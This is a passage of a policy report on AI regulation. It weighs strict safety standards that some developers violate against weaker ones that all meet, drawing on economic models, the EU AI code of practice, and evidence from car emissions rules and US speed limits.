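With an equal revenue split, the standard backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the upstream developer would lose more from lower revenue than it would save on safety. If the upstream developer receives only 20% of the revenue, it has less to gain from relying on the downstream firm, and the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this kind, some weak downstream standard backfires whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue. They found the same effect in simulations where firms also chose how well the product performed.

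In the example, minimums of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream double the final level of safety and make both firms more profitable than without regulation. Each firm was willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the regulation provides that assurance. A strict downstream standard on its own also raises safety to 1, but it leaves the downstream firm with no profit, so even a small extra cost would make that firm walk away.

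The model assumes that firms obey the rules or leave the market. Unlike the strict standards that fail because developers violate them, the weak standard here does harm only if firms comply. If the downstream firm could ignore the minimum of 0.4 without penalty, the upstream developer could no longer rely on that firm to make up the difference. The developer would go back to providing 0.25, and final safety would return to 0.5.

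If a standard applies only downstream, relaxing it to reduce violations can therefore make the product less safe than it would be with no standard. This would happen if a regulator relaxed the downstream minimum from 1 to 0.45 and the firm then complied.

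## Do demanding standards keep developers from signing up?

The models so far mostly concern rules that bind every developer in the market. Under a voluntary code or a treaty, a developer can avoid the standard by never accepting it, and no regulator can then punish it for failing to comply.

A developer signs a code only if it expects to be at least as well off inside it as outside. Suppose signing brings each of ten developers benefits worth $20 million, such as customers' trust. Meeting a safety standard of 50 costs every developer $10 million, so all ten sign. Meeting a standard of 80 costs four of them $15 million and the other six $30 million, so only four sign. If developers that stay out provide no safety, average safety across the ten is 32 under the stricter code and 50 under the weaker one.

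This is Becker's condition with the benefits of membership in place of the expected penalty. But while a heavier fine usually increases compliance with a binding rule, under a voluntary one it may also keep out developers that doubt they could always comply.

Developers can also benefit from a safety standard without signing it. If an accident at one company would damage trust in the whole industry, every developer gains from its rivals' precautions, even if it doesn't take them itself. Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties, where a country benefits from other countries' pollution cuts whether or not it makes any itself.

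### The case for modest terms

A simple model in Harstad (2024), *On International Cooperation*, shows how ambition can limit membership. Each party that provides *x* units of safety beyond what it would provide alone pays *bx*²/2, and every other party gains *c* per unit. Parties first decide whether to join. The *m* members then each provide

*x* = *w*(*m* − 1)*c*/*b*,

where *w* is the weight they give to one another's benefits. A weight of 1 maximises the members' total payoff, and a lower weight makes the terms more modest.

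A member that leaves saves its own cost of *bx*²/2. But the other *m* − 1 members now have one party fewer to benefit, so each provides *wc*/*b* less, and the leaver loses *c* for each of those units. Staying is worthwhile if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to

*m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*.

A fully ambitious agreement can therefore keep only three members, whatever the values of *b* and *c*. The table shows the model's results for ten developers, with *b* and *c* both equal to 1.

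| Weight *w* | Members | Extra safety per member | Total extra safety | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.22 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 16 | None outside |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 7.7 | None outside |

Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.22 more than triples total safety. Each member still provides two units, because the larger membership offsets the smaller weight. Once all ten developers have joined, lowering the weight further only reduces safety.

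Ten fully ambitious members would achieve much more than even the best agreement in the table. Each would provide nine units and have a payoff of 40.5. But the fully ambitious agreement would not last, because if one developer left, the other nine would each provide eight units, giving the developer that left a payoff of 72.

Two earlier papers made the general case. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett compared "narrow but deep" treaties with "broad but shallow" ones, which have the best terms possible if every country is to take part. Using a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality than usual, he showed that countries will often do better with the broad treaty. In *Modesty May Pay!* (2008), Finus and Maus showed that modest targets can raise participation and make treaties more successful, though they don't produce the best possible outcome.

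A small relaxation may not be enough to attract outsiders to an existing agreement. In the table, an outsider to the three-member agreement already receives 6, so it gains nothing by joining a five-member agreement whose members also receive 6. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, found a similar threshold in a slightly different model. An ambitious agreement in that model also has three members, and outsiders join only if members count no more than about 65% of the harm that pollution does to the group. Membership then rises to five. Finus showed that switching from the ambitious agreement to this modest one leaves everyone better off. But he could not rule out that countries starting without any agreement would settle on a modest one that does worse than an ambitious one.

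These results depend on the remaining members doing less when one leaves. Under a code with fixed terms, their obligations stay the same, so a developer that leaves saves the whole cost of complying and still benefits from what the others do. It therefore has a reason to sign only if members get something that outsiders don't, or if the code takes effect only when everyone joins.

### When ambitious terms do better

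Modest terms are less attractive if many parties would join anyway. Harstad gives the example of EU countries, which cannot easily opt out of a treaty that the rest of the EU has joined. Suppose seven of the ten developers are committed in this way. With a weight of 1, each of the seven provides six units, for a total of 42. Switching to the modest agreement that all ten would sign would reduce the total to 20 and the seven members' payoffs from 18 to 16.

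An agreement may also avoid the trade-off by setting different requirements for different members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, cite a model by Gilligan in which the trade-off arises only when all members must set their policy at the same level. In the voluntary code example, four developers could accept a standard of 80 while the other six accepted 50, for an average of 62. The developers that can meet 80 would need a reason not to choose 50, as with the menu of standards and fees described earlier.

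Broad agreements can also hold among members who care less about future benefits, if members keep their promises only because a violation would end the agreement. In Harstad's model, keeping a promise is worthwhile if *w* ≤ 2δ, where δ is the value a party places today on a dollar of benefit in the next period. The three-member agreement in the table requires δ to be at least 0.5, but 0.11 is enough for the ten-member one, because a member that broke its promise would lose the contributions of nine others.

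### Full compliance with undemanding rules

The table counts only safety beyond what each developer would have provided on its own. A compliance rate does not measure this. If every developer already scores 45, a standard of 50 that all of them meet adds only five points. A standard of 40 would also have full compliance but add nothing.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to scholars who had concluded from high compliance with treaties that enforcement matters little. They argued that states mostly sign treaties that ask for modest changes, so they have little to gain from breaking them. They compared the scholars' reasoning to judging the effect of fewer rehearsals by counting a school orchestra's mistakes, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

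"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as a treaty gets deeper. In the paper's example, two countries have tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by suspending the treaty for a time. Two periods of suspension are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

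Their historical evidence mostly fits this account. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-depleting emissions associated with the Montreal Protocol came before it was ratified. By contrast, scholars they cite describe the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. As trade rules became more demanding, governments also made it easier to punish violations.

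Some later arms treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues replied that the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened without those treaties. That is fair, but their own examples have the same problem, because measuring an agreement's depth always requires estimating what states would have done without it. Their argument shows that judging a modest agreement requires this estimate as well as a compliance rate, but it does not show that modest agreements are useless.

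### Evidence from environmental treaties

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for 37 countries, while 195 signed the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target. Harstad argues that his model can explain the difference, but two treaties are too few to test the model.

Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and examined several features of treaty depth separately. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, as the trade-off predicts. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on ratification. Financial or technical assistance raised participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes also raised it. They concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more countries.

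Using data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000, Spilker and Koubi found that countries were less likely to ratify treaties the study classed as "hard". Countries were also less likely to ratify when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority, which suggests that a refusal may reflect domestic politics as well as a treaty's terms.

Both studies cover only treaties that governments managed to negotiate. As Bernauer and colleagues acknowledged, the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. If governments drop demanding terms when they expect few countries to accept them, the studies will underestimate how strongly such terms deter participation. The results are therefore better evidence about which provisions to add to a treaty than about how strict it can be.

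### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

Letting developers refuse a safety agreement may be better than punishing all unsafe development. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reached this conclusion with an evolutionary model in which two developers race for a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* the developer suffers a disaster and loses everything.

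If both developers are unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of losing it. They do better than two safe developers if *s*(1 − *p*) > 1. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, they do better when the risk is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads because an unsafe developer can beat a safe rival to the whole prize. Above 78%, developers choose safety without sanctions.

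Sanctions on all unsafe development help when the risk is in the middle range. When the risk is below 33%, they deter unsafe development that would have benefited the developers, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator would have to know the risk to sanction only in the middle range, and it may not learn this until people are already using the technology.

In Han and colleagues' model, the two developers can instead agree in advance to develop safely. If a developer signs the agreement and then breaks it, either its rival or an institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no sanction. However, in the main version of the model, a developer that is willing to sign responds to a refusal by developing unsafely, so refusing does not guarantee a slower rival.

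In the calculations, developers mostly refuse openly to sign when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, most sign, keep their promise and punish rivals that don't. At higher risks, most develop safely without signing. The agreement therefore produces the best outcome for developers in each range without anyone measuring the risk. However, if punishing a rival slows the punisher too much, some developers sign and then cheat.

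The model's definition of over-regulation counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize the developer lost, it would be better overall for both developers to be unsafe only when the risk of disaster was below about 17%, rather than 33%. Between 17% and 33%, developers would still prefer to refuse the agreement, but society as a whole would be better off if they signed it. The case for letting them refuse is therefore weakest when most of the harm would fall on other people.

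### The EU code and the White House accord

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary but helps companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for the most advanced models. The main benefit of signing is a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and show in another way that it does, so refusing frees it from fewer obligations than staying out of a treaty would.

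The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

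These decisions do not show that strict safety requirements deter developers from signing. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta's complaint that the code went beyond the Act is about strictness, but its complaint about legal uncertainty could apply to a lenient code too. Google signed despite warning that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe, so companies with similar objections made different choices.

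Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord of September 2026, as did Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

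More of these companies accepted the accord than the code, as the treaty models would predict if the accord requires less of them. But the accord also differs from the code in subject matter and legal status, and the companies' own government made the request more than a year later. Any of these differences could explain why Meta signed the accord and not the code. By Downs and colleagues' definition, the accord's depth depends on how far its controls and audits go beyond what the six companies would have done without it, and the list of signatures cannot show that.

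## Does the answer change when one violator could cause a catastrophe?

Average safety is a poor guide when a single developer could cause most of the harm. Suppose nine of ten developers have excellent safeguards against people using AI to build a biological weapon, and the tenth has none. The average is high, but an attacker can use the tenth developer's model.

### The sum of efforts and the weakest effort

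In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished outcomes that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from outcomes that depend only on the weakest effort. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells his main example. The people of a low-lying island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. Once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, however high the others are. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, gives the weakest-link rule as

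*X* = min *x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is each person's contribution and *X* is the amount that everyone gets.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer security. In his weakest-link model, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant, so the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs limits everyone's effort. Larger groups are less reliable because they are more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. Many levels of effort can be stable, and Varian noted that a legal standard of care can help participants settle on the best one. A standard can't do this if developers expect someone to violate it, which is an argument for choosing one that all of them will meet.

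The risk of AI accidents is closer to a sum across developers, because a developer that loses control of its own model adds to the total risk whatever its rivals do. Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because attackers can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for their purpose.

### The break-even compliance rate

For risks that add up, suppose each developer has a small annual chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance is *r*₀ if it violates the standard, *r*₁ if it meets a weak standard and *r*₂ if it meets a strict one. If everyone obeys the weak standard, the average risk per developer is *r*₁. If a share *q* obey the strict standard and the rest violate it, the average is *q* × *r*₂ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀. The strict standard has the lower risk when

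*q* > (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / (*r*₀ − *r*₂).

For each complier, the numerator is the risk the weak standard removes, and the denominator is the risk the strict standard removes. This is the earlier comparison of average safety, with safety measured by risk removed instead of test scores.

In a hypothetical case, five developers each have *r*₀ = 2%, *r*₁ = 0.5% and *r*₂ = 0.1%. The break-even compliance rate is 1.5 divided by 1.9, or about 79%. If the developers' risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is as follows.

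| Standard | Developers that comply | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 of 5 | 2.5% |
| Strict | 3 of 5 | 4.2% |
| Strict | 4 of 5 | 2.4% |
| Strict | 5 of 5 | 0.5% |

The strict standard is much safer if everyone complies, slightly safer if one developer violates it and much more dangerous if two do.

Ranking the standards by risk instead of test scores can reverse their order. In the report's first example, the strict standard had the higher average score, with seven developers scoring 80 and three scoring zero, while all ten scored 50 under the weak standard. If those scores correspond to the risks used here, total annual risk is 6.5% under the strict standard and 4.9% under the weak one. The first 50 points remove almost four times as much risk as the next 30, so the strict standard adds more risk at the three developers scoring zero than it removes at the other seven.

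The formula assumes that everyone obeys the weak standard. If only 90% do, the break-even rate for the strict standard falls to 90% of 79%, or about 71%.

The size of the catastrophe also matters under the net-benefit criterion. When four of the five developers meet the strict standard, it reduces annual risk by only 0.08 percentage points more than the weak one does. At the first example's compliance costs of $25 million per developer for the strict standard and $10 million for the weak one, it costs $50 million more in total. The extra cost is worth paying only if a catastrophe would do more than about $60 billion of damage.

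The strict standard needs far more compliance if the least safe developer determines the risk for everyone. One violator then raises the total risk to *r*₀, whatever the others do. The strict standard therefore does better only if everyone complies, so the 79% threshold now applies to the chance of universal compliance. If five developers decide independently, each must have about a 95% chance of complying. With 20 developers, that rises to almost 99%.

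Brooks objected that a cautious islander in the island example could build a dyke around his own land and stay dry whatever his neighbour did. Society can sometimes protect itself from an unsafe AI developer in a similar way. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon with any developer's model. If such defences halve the risk from every developer, the break-even rate doesn't change. But if they mostly stop attacks that compliers' safeguards would have stopped anyway, they reduce *r*₀ more than *r*₁ or *r*₂. Halving only *r*₀ in the example lowers the break-even rate from 79% to 56%, so defences of this kind strengthen the case for the strict standard.

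### Which developers violate the standard

The compliance rate counts every developer equally, but violators may be more dangerous than average. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), expects that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded model whose developer controls access to it or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. He says that developers can make the first kind very secure with existing tools, but that open-weight models are hard to safeguard at all.

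If so, the developers with the highest compliance costs may also be the most dangerous to leave uncontrolled. This undermines the earlier argument that society may be better off when high-cost firms violate a standard, because that argument assumed a unit of safety was worth the same at every firm.

Most of the risk may also come from the one or two developers with the most capable models. In the table below, the five developers have different risks without safety measures, but the average is still 2%. As before, the weak standard removes 75% of a complier's risk and the strict one removes 95%. If everyone obeys the weak standard, the total risk is about 2.5% in every case.

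| Risk without safety measures | Who violates the strict standard | Compliance rate | Compliers' share of that risk | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each | Any one developer | 80% | 80% | 2.4% |
| One at 6%, four at 1% | The riskiest | 80% | 40% | 6.2% |
| Two at 4.4%, three at 0.4% | One of the riskiest two | 80% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Two at 4.4%, three at 0.4% | The safest three | 40% | 88% | 1.6% |

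The compliance rate is 80% in the first three cases, but the strict standard does better than the weak one only in the first. In the last case, the strict standard does better even though most developers violate it. The break-even rate is still 79% if we measure compliance by the compliers' share of the risk instead of their share of the developers.

A regulator that knows which developers pose the most risk may be able to set different standards for different developers. In the last case, it could apply the strict standard to the two riskiest developers and the weak one to the other three. If all five complied, the total risk would be about 0.7%. This arrangement would be harder to sustain if smaller developers caught up with the leaders, because the regulator would have to keep moving developers to the strict standard, and some of them might then violate it.

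### Safeguards that work only above a threshold

The examples so far assume that a weak standard removes most of the risk, but some safeguards do very little until they are strong enough. If it takes an hour to catch a skilled burglar, a lock that delays him by two minutes is hardly more useful than one that delays him by one.

Security against hackers can have this property. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a five-level scale of attackers, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities. Suppose the main danger is that a hostile state steals a model, and the weak standard keeps out only amateurs. The weak standard might then reduce each developer's annual risk only from 2% to 1.9%, while the strict standard still reduces it to 0.1%.

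The break-even compliance rate is now 0.1 divided by 1.9, or about 5%. Universal compliance with the weak standard leaves a total risk of 9.1%, compared with 9.6% if nobody complies with either standard. The strict standard lowers the total to 7.9% even if only one of five developers obeys it, so relaxing it to obtain full compliance would be a serious mistake.

Partial compliance with the strict standard would achieve less if all five developers had equally useful models, because the thief could steal from whichever one was unprotected. Protecting four developers would then provide hardly more security than protecting none. The strict standard would still be better for a regulator that cared only about harm, since it offers at least some chance of preventing the theft. On the net-benefit criterion, perhaps neither standard would be worth adopting unless the regulator could make everyone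 comply.

How strong a safeguard must be depends partly on how determined the attacker is. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps trying. A standard that deters criminals may therefore fail against a state that values a stolen model much more.

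It is also unclear whether stopping amateurs would remove most of the risk from misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks and found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps less capable attackers more than it helps capable ones. A weak misuse safeguard might therefore remove much of the risk in one scenario and very little in another.

### Estimating the risks

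Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that for 18 of 24 risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe over 2025–2030 is at least 10% if current practices continue. The survey counts financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as more than a million deaths, so different definitions may explain part of the gap.

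The break-even rate does not depend on the overall level of risk when individual risks are small. Risks of 0.2%, 0.05% and 0.01% give the same break-even rate, 79%, as risks ten times as large. To compare two standards by harm, a regulator mainly needs to know what proportion of a developer's risk each one removes.

The same is true of a scenario with much higher risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses illustrative numbers from the AI Futures Project in which three companies developing AI at full speed create a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. If the companies contribute equally to the risk and one ignores the cap, the chance is about 55%, so a weaker rule that all three obeyed would do better only if it brought the chance below that. In the paper's lower-risk version,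 the cap reduces the chance from 25% to 10%, and the weaker rule would have to bring it below about 15%. In both versions, the weaker rule must remove more than about 42% of the underlying hazard. These numbers are judgments about a scenario, so we can't tell from them whether any real rule would do that.

Unfortunately, current practice is worst at measuring the proportion of risk that a safeguard removes. Most developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards once a model performs well enough on a dangerous task. Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out that this approach measures abilities, not risk, so it cannot show how much the safeguards reduce risk or whether they are sufficient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that many safeguards are too new to have a record of how well they work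 in real use.

A more direct approach is to set a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Applying such a limit requires a model of the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the chance that the sequence is completed and by the harm that results. A regulator could estimate *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ by asking how each standard changes these quantities. But there is little data on actual harm from AI to check these estimates against, and the companion study of cyberattacks advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

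In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the study in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

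On these figures, the measures remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds. If a strict standard did the same for each developer, the break-even rate would be about 56% for a weak standard that removed half of the risk and about 89% for one that removed 80%. But the forecasts are for society as a whole and combine AI safeguards with DNA screening. They don't cover weaker safeguards, and they can't show what would happen if one developer refused to take part.

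Comparing developers is difficult too, because they don't all measure risk from the same starting point. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many assess only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If one developer releases an unsafe model, its rivals can report that an equally unsafe model adds little risk. Such figures don't show which violator would do the most damage. Developers also have a reason to underestimate their risk if a high estimate would trigger stricter requirements, as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) points out.

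Better estimates of how well the weak standard works would help most. If the strict standard removes 95% of a violator's risk, the break-even rate rises from about 42% to about 95% as the share removed by the weak standard rises from 40% to 90%. Uncertainty about the strict standard matters less. If the weak standard removes 75% of the risk, the break-even rate falls from 88% to 75% as the share removed by the strict standard rises from 85% to 100%.

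## What has happened when other industries tightened or relaxed standards?

A regulator could test whether a weaker standard does better by randomly assigning stricter or weaker standards to similar firms. It would inspect all the firms and penalize violations in the same way, then measure the harm the firms caused without relying on their own records. Any difference in harm would be due to the standard.

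Studies usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Some count violations instead of harm, and in others enforcement may have changed along with the standard. A laboratory experiment could control both the standard and the enforcement, but the one by Cason and Gangadharan varied inspections and fines, and its participants could not do real damage.

### Nitrogen oxide limits for European cars

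In 2015 Volkswagen was caught cheating on tests for nitrogen oxides (NOx), air pollutants from engines. Software in 11 million vehicles could recognise a laboratory test and make the engine run differently. The European Union had tightened its NOx limits several times since 2000, which raised the question of whether the tighter limits had encouraged cheating.

*The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non-compliance* (Hu, Chopra and Chen, 2021) studied the on-road emissions of 148,837 vehicles from 42 carmakers over 15 years. It used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just before and just after a rule changes. Those cases should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden rise in violations is probably due to the new rule. The study found that, without effective monitoring, tightening a limit directly increased non-compliance. Violations were more common among carmakers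 that faced closer competition or had less advanced emission controls, as the models of competition and compliance costs predict.

This comes fairly close to the ideal test, because monitoring was weak throughout and the researchers measured emissions on the road. But their outcome measure is non-compliance, which can rise even if no car gets dirtier. For example, a car that emits 100 milligrams of NOx per kilometre becomes non-compliant when the limit falls from 120 to 80.

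Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) reports that, after the scandal, the EU doubled the amount of NOx it would accept. In an earlier version of the research, Hu and Chopra put the new limit into their model, and the probability of misconduct fell by 9–11% in the short term. This result is simulated and doesn't measure what carmakers did next.

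Pollution could have risen even with fewer violations. Suppose the limit is 80 milligrams, and 40 of 100 cars emit exactly that while the other 60 emit 400, for an average of 272. The regulator then doubles the limit to 160, and the number of violators falls by 11%, to about 53. If every compliant car now emits 160, the average rises to about 288. If the original 40 stay at 80 and only the newly compliant cars emit 160, the average falls to about 256. The effect on pollution therefore depends on whether carmakers that already complied raise their emissions under the weaker limit, and the 11% figure doesn't measure that.

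Another estimate from the same research is more favourable to weaker limits. For every 1% that the EU tightened the standard, the probability of misconduct rose by 1.72%. If this is a proportional increase and violators emit twice the limit, tightening lowers average emissions only when fewer than about 37% of cars violate the standard. If violators emit four times the limit, the threshold falls to about 16%. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because doubling the limit is a far larger change than 1% but has only about six times the effect, so it would be unwise to use either to predict the effect of a different change in the standard.

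*Tightening Vehicle Emissions Standards Resulted in Higher Rates of Automaker Non-Compliance* (Luce, 2021), a university summary of the published study, says that tightening failed to reduce on-road emissions. The study's abstract makes only the narrower claim about non-compliance. If the summary is right, the stricter limits were neither better nor worse than the weaker ones at preventing harm.

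Hu blamed the cutoff, because a carmaker that just misses it gets no credit for coming close. She and her colleagues suggested stricter monitoring, rules that require a particular technology, or letting carmakers borrow emission credits. The EU also began to introduce a test that would be harder to cheat, so a later fall in emissions would not show that relaxing the limit had worked.

### Carbon dioxide and gaming the test

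Official records can also exaggerate the benefits of a strict standard. In 2007 the EU announced its first limit on carbon dioxide from new cars, which aimed to cut emissions by 18%. Each carmaker's new cars had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre, with an allowance for heavier vehicles. Average official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, and every major carmaker met the target by 2014, a year before it became fully binding.

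Much of this improvement appeared in official ratings but not on the road. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) compared the official ratings of cars sold in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011 with estimates of their on-road fuel use, based on drivers' fuel purchases and odometer readings. After 2007, official ratings improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, after adjusting for changes in the cars' size, weight and power. On-road fuel use improved only about 0.7 points a year faster. Reynaert concluded that about 70% of the additional improvement in official ratings came from gaming, which improves a car's test result but not its emissions on the road.

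Comparing emissions before and after 2007 cannot isolate the effect of the standard, because a recession began soon afterwards and many countries changed their car taxes. Reynaert therefore simulated the standard on its own, using a model of the car market based on data from before the announcement. In the simulation, the standard reduced actual emissions by 5%. That figure depends on his estimate of gaming, which he had for only a limited sample of cars.

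The penalty was graduated, but this did not prevent the problem. A carmaker whose cars averaged 146 grams, about the level in 2007, would have owed €1,280 for each car it sold, and one closer to the target would have owed less. But the penalty depended on official ratings, so a carmaker could reduce it by gaming the test as well as by building cleaner cars.

The standard still reduced harm compared with having none, since emissions fell by 5%. But the costs to buyers and carmakers exceeded the value of the reduction in carbon dioxide. The net benefit became slightly positive when Reynaert included other effects, such as less congestion and fuel savings that buyers had undervalued.

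Reynaert simulated other changes to the policy, but he did not test whether a weaker limit would have done better. Without the allowance for heavier cars, actual emissions would have fallen by 11%, because carmakers would have changed which cars they sold instead of gaming the test. According to a summary of the same research, Reynaert (2020) also found that better enforcement would have cut emissions much more and made the policy worthwhile overall. Buyers and carmakers would have faced higher costs, but the extra benefits would have outweighed them.

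Actual emissions can differ from a regulator's forecast for reasons other than cheating. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compared the EPA's forecasts for its 2007 truck rules with outcomes in 2022 and found that the agency had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. The paper corrected assumptions about, among other things, how many trucks companies would sell, how soon owners would scrap them and how much they would drive them. A regulator that attributed the whole gap to violations might relax or tighten the rule for the wrong reason.

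### The 65 mph speed limit

American speed limits are the best-known evidence that a weaker standard can save lives. From 1974 the national maximum was 55 mph. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, the main long-distance highways outside cities, and 40 states soon did.

Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, argued that the lower limit had wasted police time. A state could lose federal highway money if most of its drivers broke the limit, so police had a reason to concentrate on the roads with the most speeding. An official study in 1984 found that patrols spent 29% of their hours on rural interstates, where only 9% of deaths occurred. Lave and Elias thought a higher limit would free police for work such as catching drunk drivers, and might also attract drivers from more dangerous roads.

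They therefore compared death rates across all of a state's roads. From 1986 to 1988, deaths per mile driven fell by 6.15% in the states that raised the limit and by 2.62% in those that did not, a fall of about 3.6% relative to the states that kept the limit. They also analysed monthly data from 1976 to 1990, allowing for unemployment, seat-belt laws and long-term trends, and estimated a reduction of 3.4–5.1%.

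If Lave and Elias were right, a standard can do harm by taking enforcement away from places where it would prevent more deaths. The earlier models mostly leave this out because they consider one standard at a time. In this case, federal rules made the problem worse by tying money to the compliance rate rather than to deaths.

But the evidence that police moved to other work was weak. Nevada reported shifting officers, four other states implied that they had, and an official of the police chiefs' association said the same in a personal communication. The evidence on traffic was better. In the states that raised the limit, traffic on rural interstates grew 1.73 times as fast as traffic overall, although it might have grown quickly there anyway.

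*A Reexamination of Resource Allocation Responses to the 65-MPH Speed Limit* (Greenstone, 2002) found no evidence that police or traffic shifted in response to the higher limit. Greenstone concluded that the limit's effect should be judged on rural interstates alone, where death rates rose sharply. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone) estimated the increase at roughly 35%.

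The size of the claimed benefit is another reason for doubt. If rural interstates account for 9% of deaths and the new limit increases deaths there by 15%, the low end of the early estimates, then deaths on all other roads would have to fall by about 5% for total deaths to fall by 3.4%. That is a large effect for a modest shift in patrols and traffic. Because rural interstates account for so few deaths, a statewide comparison could also miss a serious increase there.

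Ashenfelter and Greenstone also found that average speeds rose by only about 2.5 mph when the limit rose by 10 mph. Many drivers had probably been exceeding the old limit, but it still seems to have held speeds down.

### Partial compliance as a hazard

Lave had another argument for the higher limit, which doesn't depend on moving police. Crashes are more likely when some cars travel much faster or slower than the rest. ACCESS Magazine's *Deja Vu All Over Again* describes a case where most drivers want to go faster than 55 mph but only some obey the limit. Raising the limit lets the law-abiding drivers speed up, so cars travel at more similar speeds. If half of drivers obey a 55 mph limit and the rest drive at 70, the gap is 15 mph. Raising the limit to 65 could shrink the gap to 5 mph.

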